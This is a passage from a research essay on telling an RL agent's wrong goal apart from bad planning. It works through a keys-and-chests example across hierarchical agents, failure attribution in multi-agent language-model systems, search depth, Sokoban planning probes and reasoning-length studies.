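| No detours | No detours | The trained components cause detours only in combination |

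The last result can occur if the manager sets a new subgoal only at fixed intervals. Suppose each subgoal lasts eight steps, and the trained worker fetches a key in three. The subgoal is still "get a key", so the worker spends the remaining five steps fetching another. A correct worker would stop after the first key, and a correct manager would change the subgoal as soon as the agent had one. Replacing either component therefore prevents the detour. Whether the worker or the manager was at fault depends on whether "get a key" meant one key or as many as possible.

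The experimenter would also need to switch off any deliberate randomness. The agent in Kulkarni and colleagues' sample run was set to explore at random 10% of the time, so a single request for a surplus key in such a run could be a random choice.

No one seems to have published a test of surplus keys on a hierarchical agent. Researchers have used games with keys to test whether such agents can get a key they need. In *Discrete Factorial Representations as an Abstraction for Goal Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the agent has to pick up a key and open a chest. In *Hierarchical Active Inference using Successor Representations* (2026), it needs a key to unlock the goal, and *Learning World Graphs to Accelerate Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses mazes with keys and doors. The key-and-chest game would be a good place to start, because the manager earns the game's reward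 and the worker earns reward only for reaching the position the manager has chosen. An experimenter could add surplus keys and replace the manager's choices with hand-picked positions.

The manager would be harder to replace in other agents. A hand-coded manager can't easily send Vezhnevets and colleagues' worker to a chest, because the worker only takes directions in a space that the network has learned. The experimenter would have to reuse a direction from a run in which the trained manager had sent the worker to a chest. Vezhnevets and colleagues did something similar in Seaquest, a submarine game. They recorded the manager's subgoals, picked one, and gave it to the worker for a whole episode. One of these fixed subgoals made the submarine surface for air.

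The manager may also have little effect on what the agent does. *Feature Control as Intrinsic Motivation for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes an agent with two components that did well in Montezuma's Revenge. In a later update, the researchers reported that an agent without a manager did just as well with a similar combination of rewards, and that the manager's decisions didn't seem to contribute much. An experimenter should therefore also try a manager that sets subgoals at random. If the agent behaves the same, its detours can't depend on which subgoals the manager sets.

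### How the test can blame the wrong component

A manager learns to work with a particular worker, so its choices can reflect the worker's weaknesses. In Kulkarni and colleagues' agent, the manager estimates the value of setting subgoal $g$ in state $s$ as

$$Q_2(s,g)=\mathbb{E}\big[F+\gamma\,\max_{h}\,Q_2(z,h)\big],$$

where $F$ is the total reward the game pays while the worker pursues $g$, $z$ is the state in which the worker stops, and $h$ stands for any subgoal the manager could set next. A different worker would take a different number of steps or stop in a different state, so the same subgoal could have a different value.

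Suppose a worker always reaches objects up to five squares away but fails on half of longer trips. The agent already holds a key, and the only chest is eight squares away. A surplus key lies off the direct route, five squares from both the agent and the chest. With a discount factor of 0.999 per move, sending the worker straight to the chest is worth about 0.50, and sending it via the key is worth about 0.99. The manager should therefore set the surplus key as the subgoal, even though the agent needs it only as a waypoint.

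The substitution test would place the error in this manager. Paired with a correct worker, the manager would probably keep setting the key as a subgoal, because it had learned to do so, and the detours would stop if a correct manager replaced it. But with the correct manager, the agent would open the chest only half as often. The experimenter should therefore count opened chests as well as surplus keys, and check whether the original manager stops setting the key as a subgoal after retraining with a better worker.

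Workers also change during training, which makes old records of subgoals misleading. Dayan and Hinton dealt with this by letting a manager learn only from occasions when the levels below had achieved the subgoal it set. *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Lee and colleagues, 2018) introduces HIRO, a method that reuses old experience by replacing each recorded subgoal with one that would make the current worker likely to repeat the old worker's moves. HIRO chooses from ten candidates: the original subgoal, the change of position that happened, and eight random variations on that change.

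Suppose the manager sent an early worker to a chest, but it wandered to a key. The worker has since learned to follow subgoals, so under its current policy those moves fit "go to the key's square" much better than "go to the chest". HIRO would probably replace the recorded subgoal with the key's square. This helps the manager learn what its current worker would do, but the record now shows the old worker following a subgoal that the manager never set. Anyone trying to trace the error would need a separate log of the original subgoals.

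Even an accurate log can be hard to interpret if the agent has learned its own subgoals. Vezhnevets and colleagues looked for the later state that most closely matched each direction their manager set in Montezuma's Revenge. In many of these states, the agent was near a ladder or the key. But the manager's goal might have been the key, the place where it lay, or the points for picking it up, and we can't tell which from the matching state.

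Director, the agent in *Deep Hierarchical Planning from Pixels* (2022), can use a learned model of the game to decode its subgoals into images. An image of the agent standing next to a key is easier to understand than a list of numbers, but it doesn't show which part of the scene mattered to the manager. Director's manager also earns a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, so it might choose a scene full of keys because it rarely saw one in training. To find out what a subgoal means to the worker, an experimenter could hold it fixed, as Vezhnevets and colleagues did, and move the key. If the worker follows the key, the subgoal is about the key, at least to the worker.

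### Why a faulty manager could have either fault

Suppose the substitution test clearly shows that the manager selects "get a key" when the agent needs no more keys. We could say that the agent has a wrong goal, because the manager sets the goals, or that it plans badly, because the manager chooses the means. Locating the fault in the manager doesn't settle the question, because "get a key" is both the manager's action and the worker's goal. As before, a bad plan can be redescribed as a wrong goal one level down, but here the two levels are real components.

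All four readings of the key collector could apply to the manager alone. It may set a surplus key as a subgoal because it values keys, follows a crude plan, assumes that keys are scarce, or reacts by reflex to any key it sees.

The manager might also lack the information it needs. Dayan and Hinton hide information as well as rewards, so a manager observes the state only in as much detail as its own choices require. In their maze, its observations might include which quarter the agent was in but not the exact square. If a manager observed where the keys and chests were but not how many keys the agent held, it couldn't determine when to stop setting keys as subgoals. The fault would then be in the designer's choice of what the manager observes.

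In Kulkarni and colleagues' agent, valuing keys is especially hard to separate from having a false belief about them. The manager picks the subgoal with the highest estimate $Q_2$, except when it explores at random. If it picks a useless key outside exploration, the estimate for the key is too high compared with the estimate for the chest. This error is both a false prediction about reward and the reason the manager prefers the key. In the key collector, by contrast, the critic's estimates play no part in choosing moves after training, so a mistaken estimate can't directly cause a detour.

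This manager's discounting can also make it look as if it follows a crude rule. In the formula for $Q_2$, the discount factor $\gamma$ applies once per subgoal, however many steps the worker takes. Kulkarni and colleagues set it to 0.99, so choosing a surplus key before the chest reduces the chest's value by 1%, whether the key is two squares away or twenty. If $\gamma$ applied to every move, a detour of 20 squares each way would reduce it by 33%. Distance therefore has little effect on the manager's choices, as long as the worker doesn't run out of time. If the manager also put even a slight value on keys, and opening the last chest ended the game, it would send the worker to the far end of the maze for a key. Ignoring distance would have been evidence for a fixed "keys first" rule in the key collector, but here it could come from the manager's training objective. Dietterich's method discounts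 by $\gamma^N$ instead, where $N$ is the number of steps a subtask takes, so longer subtasks reduce the value of later rewards more.

If the test points to the worker, the worker's error could still be either a misgeneralized goal or a bad plan. Suppose the manager sets a chest as the goal and the worker fetches a key. The worker's intended goal is whatever the manager sets, so the worker may have misgeneralized by learning "go to the key" because the manager usually set that goal in training. Or it may be trying to reach the chest by a poor route that happens to pass the key.

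Finding the faulty component is still useful. A designer can replace or retrain a manager without knowing why it sends the worker to too many keys, and can keep a worker that works well. Knowing that the fault is in the manager also makes further tests easier, because the manager makes only a few choices per maze. An experimenter could vary the numbers of keys and chests and record each subgoal directly instead of inferring it from the agent's moves.

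### Tracing failures in systems of language models

Many systems built from language models also divide planning from execution. One model breaks a task into steps and assigns them to others that browse the web, read files or run code. The models exchange messages in ordinary language, which might make a faulty component easier to find. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested how well language models could identify the faulty component from logs of failed runs.

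Their definition of the error to look for resembles the substitution test, except that it replaces one action instead of a whole component. Let $Z(\tau)$ be 1 if run $\tau$ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Take the action of component $i$ at step $t$, replace it with a correct one, and adjust the later actions to follow on correctly. Call the new run $\tau^{(i,t)}$. The original action was a decisive error if

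$$Z(\tau)=1 \quad\text{and}\quad Z(\tau^{(i,t)})=0.$$

If a run has several decisive errors, the failure is attributed to the earliest one. Suppose an agent has time to open every chest if it makes at most one detour for a surplus key, but it makes three. Correcting the first detour and everything after it would save the run, and so would correcting the second and everything after that. Both are therefore decisive, and the failure is attributed to the first. The third isn't decisive, because by then it is too late to open every chest. If the agent had opened every chest in time despite its detours, none of them would be decisive, since the run wouldn't have failed.

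Tracing a failure to its earliest error will often lead to the manager, because the manager requests a key before the worker goes to get it. But if the manager requests too many keys because a worker has already miscounted the chests, the earliest error is the worker's.

Zhang and colleagues collected 184 failures from 127 systems. All but one of the systems came from an algorithm that assembled a team of models for each task. The other was Magentic-One, a hand-built team that includes a planner called the Orchestrator and a web-browsing component called WebSurfer. Three experts read the logs and labelled the component and step responsible for each failure, which took each expert between 23 and 31 hours. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and settled these by discussion. The labels treated as correct are therefore judgments about what would have happened if a step had gone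 differently.

The researchers then tested three ways of having GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, find the errors. It read the whole log at once, went through it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly decided which half contained the error. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over tests in which GPT-4o was and wasn't given the correct answer to the original task.

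| Method | Component, generated systems | Component, hand-built system | Step, generated systems | Step, hand-built system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 52.7 | 54.3 | 13.0 | 4.4 |
| Step by step | 30.6 | 33.6 | 20.4 | 7.9 |
| Repeated halving | 37.1 | 44.0 | 20.3 | 6.9 |
| Random guess | 29.1 | 12.0 | 19.1 | 4.2 |

Reading the whole log was the best way to identify the component, and it was right about half the time. No method was much better than random guessing for finding the exact step. The generated systems' runs lasted at most ten steps, so a random guess was right in 19% of cases. Accuracy in finding the step fell to nearly zero in the hand-built system's longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, which are designed for more extensive reasoning, didn't consistently do better than GPT-4o.

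The methods were more useful for finding patterns across many failures. In the hand-built system, the experts attributed failures to WebSurfer most often, and so did all three methods. A designer could have used any of the methods to correctly identify which component to improve first, even though many of the individual attributions were wrong.

Newer models still have difficulty identifying the exact step where an error occurred. *ReCast* (2026) reports tests of three 2026 models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, on Zhang and colleagues' set of failures and on TraceElephant, a newer benchmark from *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026). When the models went through the logs step by step, they found the right step in about 11% to 32% of cases, depending on the model and the set of failures. These tests used simple prompting, and more specialized methods may do better.

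Knowing the correct answer to the task also helps. It raised GPT-4o's step-by-step accuracy on the generated systems from 15.3% to 25.5%. But *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) withholds the answer in most of its experiments, because people tracing real failures often don't have it.

As *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out, one component may act many times in a run, so a method can identify the right component but the wrong step. For example, a planner might ask for five keys when the agent needs only the first three. Blaming the planner would be correct, but it wouldn't identify which requests were mistakes.

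Even correctly identifying the component and step at fault would not show why the error happened. A planner could ask for the fourth key because it had miscounted the chests or because it treated keys as worth having, and both mistakes would get the same label. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lets models name several steps that contributed to a failure, and requires them to explain what went wrong at each one and what the component should have done instead. Another language model grades each explanation from 1 to 10, partly by how well it agrees with human annotators. A high grade therefore shows that the explanation is plausible to people who know what happened in the run. To find out whether the planner had miscounted, someone would have to correct its count and see if it still asked for the key.

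## Would better planning correct a wrong subgoal?

Whether better planning would stop an agent from fetching useless keys depends on why it fetches them. The easiest case to work through is an agent that plans by search. It tries sequences of moves in a model of the game, up to a fixed length called the search depth. For each sequence, it adds up the expected rewards, plus an estimate of the return from the point where the search stops. It makes the first move of the sequence with the highest total, then searches again from its new position.

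If this agent searches, it could fetch surplus keys for any of four reasons. Its estimate of value at the search limit may overrate keys, the reward it adds up may include keys, its model may contain chests that aren't there, or it may have to choose from a poor list of subgoals. Deeper search reliably removes the error only when the estimate is the cause, and even then searching slightly deeper can make the error worse. If the agent instead acts on reflex, it doesn't search at all. Replacing the reflex with a planner would give results that depend on the planner's reward and model.

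### If the estimate overrates keys

Suppose the agent counts only chests as reward and has a correct model of the maze, but its estimate of the remaining return can be wrong by up to $\varepsilon$. Let the search depth be $H$ moves. The agent discounts the estimate by $\gamma^H$, so the value it assigns to each possible first move is wrong by at most $\gamma^H\varepsilon$. At worst, it underrates the best move by that amount and overrates another move by the same amount. The move it makes can therefore be up to $2\gamma^H\varepsilon$ worse than the best one. It could repeat this mistake on every move, so its total loss is at most

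$$2\gamma^H\varepsilon\,(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots)=\frac{2\gamma^H\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

Each extra move of depth multiplies this bound by $\gamma$, so a deep enough search makes the loss as small as we like.

In the corridor used earlier, the agent holds a key for the only chest, which is two squares to its right. Two surplus keys lie three and four squares to its left. The discount factor is 0.9. Suppose the agent's estimate is exactly right except that it adds 0.5 for each surplus key the agent holds when the search stops. With a search depth of 4, the agent can reach both keys. It would then open the chest on its tenth move, which contributes $0.9^9$, or about 0.39. The two surplus keys contribute $0.9^4$, or about 0.66. The total is about 1.04, while opening the chest first is worth only 0.90, so the agent goes left.

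With a depth of 8, the detour is worth only 0.82 because the agent discounts the overrated keys more heavily. Opening the chest first leaves time to fetch both keys before the limit, so that plan is worth 0.90 + 0.43 = 1.33, and the agent goes to the chest.

More depth doesn't steadily improve the agent's behaviour, though. With a search depth of 3 moves, the agent could reach only one surplus key before the limit, so the detour would be worth about 0.84 and the agent opens the chest. At depth 4 it takes the detour, and it doesn't stop doing so until depth 7.

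The bound is also very loose. The two overrated keys make $\varepsilon$ equal to 1, so at a depth of 4 the bound is about 13, although the agent can't earn more than 1 in this maze. To bring the bound below 0.1, the agent would need a depth of 51, or about 9,900 with a discount factor of 0.999. It could avoid relying on estimates by searching to the end of the episode. Episodes last at most 128 steps in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' version of the game, but with four possible moves at each step, there are far too many sequences to try them all.

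The same error does more damage if opening the last chest ends the game. Suppose an agent with a depth of 4 has fetched both surplus keys and is standing next to the chest. Opening the chest now is worth 1. If the agent waits four moves instead, the estimate will be 2 (1 for the chest and 1 for the keys), which is worth about 1.31 after discounting. So it waits, and because each new search gives the same result, it keeps planning to open the chest later and never opens it. With a depth of 7 or more, it would open the chest at once.

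### If keys are part of the reward

Deeper search can't correct an agent that values keys for themselves, because search doesn't change the reward it maximizes. Let $w$ be the value of a key to the agent, as a multiple of the value of a chest. If $w$ is 1 and play continues after the last chest, fetching the keys first is worth 1.93 and opening the chest first is worth 1.91. Fetching the keys first is therefore the best plan under the agent's reward, and any search that covers all ten moves will find it.

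A shallower search can hide the preference. Suppose the agent searches only eight or nine moves ahead and ignores everything beyond them. It opens the chest first, because the detour would not reach the chest until the tenth move. If it searched ten moves ahead, it would take the detour again.

If $w$ is 0.5, opening the chest first is worth 1.40 and the detour is worth 1.16. Suppose an agent with these values follows a crude habit of taking all the keys first, and a designer replaces the habit with a full planner. The agent now opens the chest first, then walks back for the two useless keys. It still values keys, but it collects them later because that order is worth more. An observer who stopped watching when the chest opened would miss this, and might think the designer had corrected the agent's goal.

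If the last chest ends the game, the full planner doesn't even improve the order. The detour is worth 1.16 and the chest alone 0.90, so the agent goes left. With a discount factor close to 1, the agent would take the detour even if it valued keys only slightly, and better planning would only make it collect them more reliably.

### If the model contains chests that aren't there

For the belief reading, suppose again that the agent's model contains three imaginary chests just beyond the surplus keys. If the agent searches five moves ahead or fewer, it opens the real chest, because it can reach at most one imaginary chest in that time. If it searches six moves ahead, it can reach two, which together are worth 1.25, so it goes left. Deeper searches lead to the same choice, because they make better use of a model that is wrong.

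The table shows where the agent goes first for these three causes. The second column uses the estimate that adds 0.5 per surplus key. In the other two columns, the agent counts nothing beyond its search limit.

| Search depth | Estimate overrates keys | A key is worth a chest ($w=1$) | Three imaginary chests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Chest | Chest | Chest |
| 4 | Keys | Keys | Chest |
| 6 | Keys | Keys | Keys |
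| 8 | Chest | Chest | Keys |
| 10 or more | Chest | Keys | Keys |

An experimenter who compared only search depths 4 and 8 couldn't tell whether the estimate was wrong or the agent valued keys, because the detour would disappear in both cases. Searching to depth 10 would distinguish them. If the detour persists at every search depth, the agent may value keys or have a false model, and the experimenter would have to correct the model to find out which.

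### If the agent can choose only from poor subgoals

An agent may also search over subgoals instead of single moves, as the manager in a hierarchical agent could. Suppose it starts without a key in this corridor:

```
 key   key    .    key   agent   .   chest
 -4    -3    -2    -1      0    +1    +2
```

The best plan is to take the key on the left and turn back, which opens the chest on the fourth move and earns 0.73. But suppose the agent has learned only two subgoals, "collect every key" and "open a chest". It can't open a chest without a key, so it has to collect every key first. It then opens the chest on the tenth move and earns 0.39. Even if its reward, model and estimates are perfect, searching further ahead won't change what it does. In Dietterich's terms, the agent is hierarchically optimal, because no policy that fits its subgoals earns more.

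The agent would stop taking this detour if it learned the subgoal "collect one key" or could abandon a subgoal halfway. Both changes would improve its planning by giving it more options rather than a longer search.

### When an agent with a learned model searches more

A trained agent usually has to learn both its model and its estimates, so several of these faults can occur together. In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) studied MuZero, which learns a model of its game, a policy that suggests moves to try, and a value function that gives the estimate at the search limit. They tested it on eight tasks, including Go, Sokoban, Atari games and the control of simulated bodies. None of these tasks involved a useless subgoal, so the results are only indirect evidence about surplus keys.

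Most of the benefit of planning came during training. On a scale where an untrained policy scores 0% and the full agent 100%, a version that looked only one step ahead when learning and never searched to choose its moves had a median score of 46.7%. A version that searched throughout training but not in the test scored 90.3%. Search had given the policy better moves to imitate and better experience to learn from. A key collector trained this way would gain much less. It could learn to open chests faster in its training mazes, but those mazes contain no surplus keys, so search couldn't teach it what to do with a key it can't use.

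Extra search in the test did little. In one comparison, the full agents scored 7.4 percentage points higher than the same agents without search. Hamrick and colleagues then raised the budget from between 10 and 50 simulated sequences per move in most games to 625, and the median score fell 4.7 points below that of the full agents. They suggest that small errors in the learned model add up over longer sequences. But replacing the learned model with a perfect simulator raised the median by only about 2 points, so the model wasn't the only limit.

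Hamrick and colleagues replaced MuZero's usual search, in which the learned policy steers the agent towards plausible moves, with a breadth-first search that tries every move. Performance fell sharply, even with the perfect simulator. In Sokoban, the agent did much worse than it would have by just following its policy. They attribute this to the value function, which is probably least accurate for positions reached by moves the policy rarely makes. A broader search reaches more of those positions, and the agent then picks whichever one it overrates most.

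The same thing could happen with surplus keys. In the test, keys still open chests and walls still stay where they are, so a good model of the rules should carry over from training. But an agent trained where chests are plentiful has never held more keys than there are chests, so its value function was not trained on such positions. If the value function overrates them, a search that stops at one will lead the agent to collect surplus keys.

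The model may carry over less well than this suggests. As *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (2021) explains, MuZero's model learns only to predict future rewards, values and actions. Training doesn't require it to track details that never affected these, which could include whether a key is surplus.

Hamrick and colleagues also trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes of Minipacman, a small version of Ms. Pacman, and tested how well they generalized to new mazes, some of a different type. With the learned model, searching up to 125 sequences per move helped very slightly, and searching more made performance drop sharply. The simulator helped more, especially for agents that had seen few mazes, but performance levelled off far below what an agent could achieve by training on the new task. At 3,125 sequences, performance fell even with the simulator. Search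 could compensate when mazes were slightly unfamiliar, but it couldn't replace a policy and a value function that worked in the new mazes.

### Thinking time in Sokoban

An agent can also plan without a built-in search. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network to play Sokoban, where the agent has to push four boxes onto four targets and one wrong push can make a puzzle unsolvable. The network had a memory and processed each image several times before moving, but it was given neither a model of the game nor a search procedure. After a billion training steps, it solved 99% of new puzzles of ordinary difficulty.

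The network also solved more puzzles if it received the first image several times before it had to move. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained the same kind of network and found that six of these repeats, called thinking steps, raised its success rate by 4.7%. The benefit shrank slightly beyond 16 steps. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) gives the same figure for ten repeats.

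This study comes closer to the question about subgoals because its agent was rewarded for reaching one. The agent received 1 point for pushing a box onto a target and 10 for finishing the puzzle, and lost 0.1 per step. It could therefore pursue the subgoal of placing one box at the expense of solving the puzzle. In the puzzles that it solved only when given six thinking steps, those steps kept it from placing its first box about four steps too early, which could block the other boxes.

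So better planning corrected a subgoal that the agent had pursued too soon. But every box in Sokoban has to reach a target eventually, so the agent only had to change the order. The reward for finishing was also larger than the reward for any single box, so an agent that planned further had a reason to favour the whole puzzle. A surplus key, by contrast, never becomes useful, and an agent that values keys for themselves has no larger reward to gain by leaving them.

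Taufeeque and colleagues then looked for the plan inside the network. They trained a simple probe to predict from the activations which way the agent would push each box, then edited the activations to change the prediction. The agent's pushes changed to match in 49.3% of cases on average. The figure rose to 82.5% when an edit counted as successful if it worked for any of the other directions that didn't obviously trap the box. The plan the probe detects therefore influences what the agent does, and it becomes longer and more accurate as the agent gets more time.

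When the researchers stopped imposing a poor plan, the agent usually worked out a better one and followed it. We should expect this from an agent with a sound goal but a bad plan. An agent whose goal was to collect surplus keys might abandon an imposed plan just as quickly, but it would return to a plan that included the keys.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) also decoded plans from such a network and steered the agent by changing them. In one example, the network represents a short route for a box that turns out not to work, then replaces it with a longer one that does. They describe the process as a search that runs forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. They found that plans appeared at the same stage of training as the network's ability to benefit from extra time.

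Taufeeque and colleagues are less sure that the network searches. They found no sign that it holds several plans at once and picks the one with the highest value, though they have low confidence in this negative result. With extra time, a network that compares the values of plans could switch from collecting a surplus key to going straight to the chest, while one that only improves a single plan might just find a shorter route to the key.

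Extra thinking time also can't make up for every limitation. Taufeeque and colleagues altered the network's output so that it could play on larger boards, then tested it on long zigzag paths. The network solved boards of up to 15 by 15 squares and failed on every larger one, however many thinking steps it had.

The Sokoban agent can gain thinking time by walking in circles. It did this mostly in the first few moves of a puzzle, and its plan improved about 60% faster during the circles than at comparable moments elsewhere. When the researchers gave it six thinking steps at the start, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared. An observer might have mistaken the circling for bad planning, but the agent was using it to plan. Langosco and colleagues' key collector has no memory, so it couldn't use thinking time, and its detours can't have this purpose.

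### Does longer reasoning help a language model?

Language models can plan by writing out their reasoning, so letting them reason for longer is the nearest equivalent to a deeper search. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* reports the only result about a useless subgoal, but it didn't vary the amount of reasoning in the mazes with a useless key, so it doesn't show whether more reasoning helps. The other evidence is about irrelevant information, which is similar to a useless key because the model has to recognize that it doesn't matter.

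Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, asked models simple counting questions padded with irrelevant material. A prompt might mention an apple and an orange, include as many as five sentences about probabilities, and ask how many fruits there are. Claude Opus 4 was right nearly every time when it reasoned little, but only about 85–90% of the time when it reasoned at length. Some of its written reasoning included the simple answer and then returned to the irrelevant numbers. OpenAI's o3 was more stable. With computer code as the irrelevant material, it became more accurate when the researchers set it to reason more.

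The models also applied complicated solutions to easy questions that looked like famous puzzles. One question was worded like the birthday paradox, which concerns the chance that two people in a room share a birthday, but asked only how many rooms there were. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek R1 did worse on such questions the longer they reasoned. A model that has learned to associate keys with progress in games could make a similar mistake and use its extra reasoning to find a purpose for a key.

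In a third task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. Study hours were the best predictor. With more reasoning, Claude Opus 4 gave less weight to study hours and more to sleep and stress, which sound plausible but predicted grades less well. Giving the model eight or sixteen examples of other students with their grades largely corrected this. The model needed information about which habits mattered, which more reasoning didn't supply. Similarly, the agent in the corridor with imaginary chests needs a correct count of the chests rather than a deeper search.

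These results don't mean that longer reasoning is generally harmful. Gema and colleagues designed their tasks to expose such failures, and the models stayed accurate on standard arithmetic tests when they reasoned for longer. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) also found that the effect of length depended on distraction. Without distracting material, longer answers were more accurate on two benchmarks and less accurate on two others. With the most misleading material, longer answers were less accurate on all four benchmarks for every model tested.

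It's also unclear how much of the harm comes from the length itself. *Lost in the Noise* compared five answers to each question, sorted by length, and Gema and colleagues did the same in one of their two set-ups. This rules out the explanation that harder questions get longer answers, but a model may still write more because its reasoning has already gone wrong. In the other set-up, Gema and colleagues told the models how much to reason, and some of the effects were weaker. With five irrelevant sentences, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% for its shortest answers to 30% for its longest, but there was no such drop when the researchers set the amount of reasoning.

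### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail in the same way each time or in a different way on each attempt. They gave each model the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}.$$

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measure how much its answers differ between attempts. They measure incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance. This share is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake, and 1 if its mistakes follow no pattern.

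The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Errors became less consistent as the models reasoned longer or took more actions. This held even among attempts at the same science question or programming task, although longer and shorter attempts were about equally accurate. But giving the models a larger reasoning budget made them more accurate and, except for Claude Sonnet 4, slightly more consistent. So allowing more reasoning may help a little, even though errors are less consistent in unusually long attempts.

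Hägele and colleagues associate bias with the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. But a fixed rule such as "take all keys first" also produces the same error every time. Their measure can therefore distinguish consistent errors from inconsistent behaviour, but it can't show whether the agent wants keys or wants chests and follows a bad plan.

The measure could give opposite answers for the language model that took a useless key in 17% of its runs, depending on how those runs were distributed across mazes. Suppose each run scores 1 if the model took the key and 0 if it didn't, and the right answer is 0. If the model had a 17% chance of taking the key in every maze, the squared bias would be $0.17^2$, or about 0.03, and the variance $0.17\times0.83$, or about 0.14. Incoherence would be 0.83, which looks like occasional distraction. If the model always took the key in 17% of the mazes and never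 in the rest, incoherence would be 0, which looks like a rule or a preference that only some mazes bring out. Researchers would need many runs in each maze to tell these cases apart.

Hägele and colleagues also trained networks of different sizes to imitate a simple mathematical optimizer, which moves step by step towards the lowest point of a curved surface. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance. The researchers conclude that larger networks learn the right objective sooner than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps. But every training example pointed to the same objective, so the networks had no proxy to learn instead. The researchers expect bias to dominate in very capable models if the training objective poorly matches what designers want. In keys and chests the reward is correct, but the training mazes hardly penalize an agent for also valuing keys, so greater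 capability might again leave a consistent error.

Averaging several attempts is another way to use more computation. When Hägele and colleagues averaged OpenAI o4-mini's answers to science questions, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers and bias stayed the same. If a model had a 17% chance of taking a useless key in each maze, a majority vote among several planned routes would nearly always skip it. An agent that follows a fixed "keys first" rule, or that values keys enough to outweigh the detour, would plan the same detour every time, so voting would not change its route.
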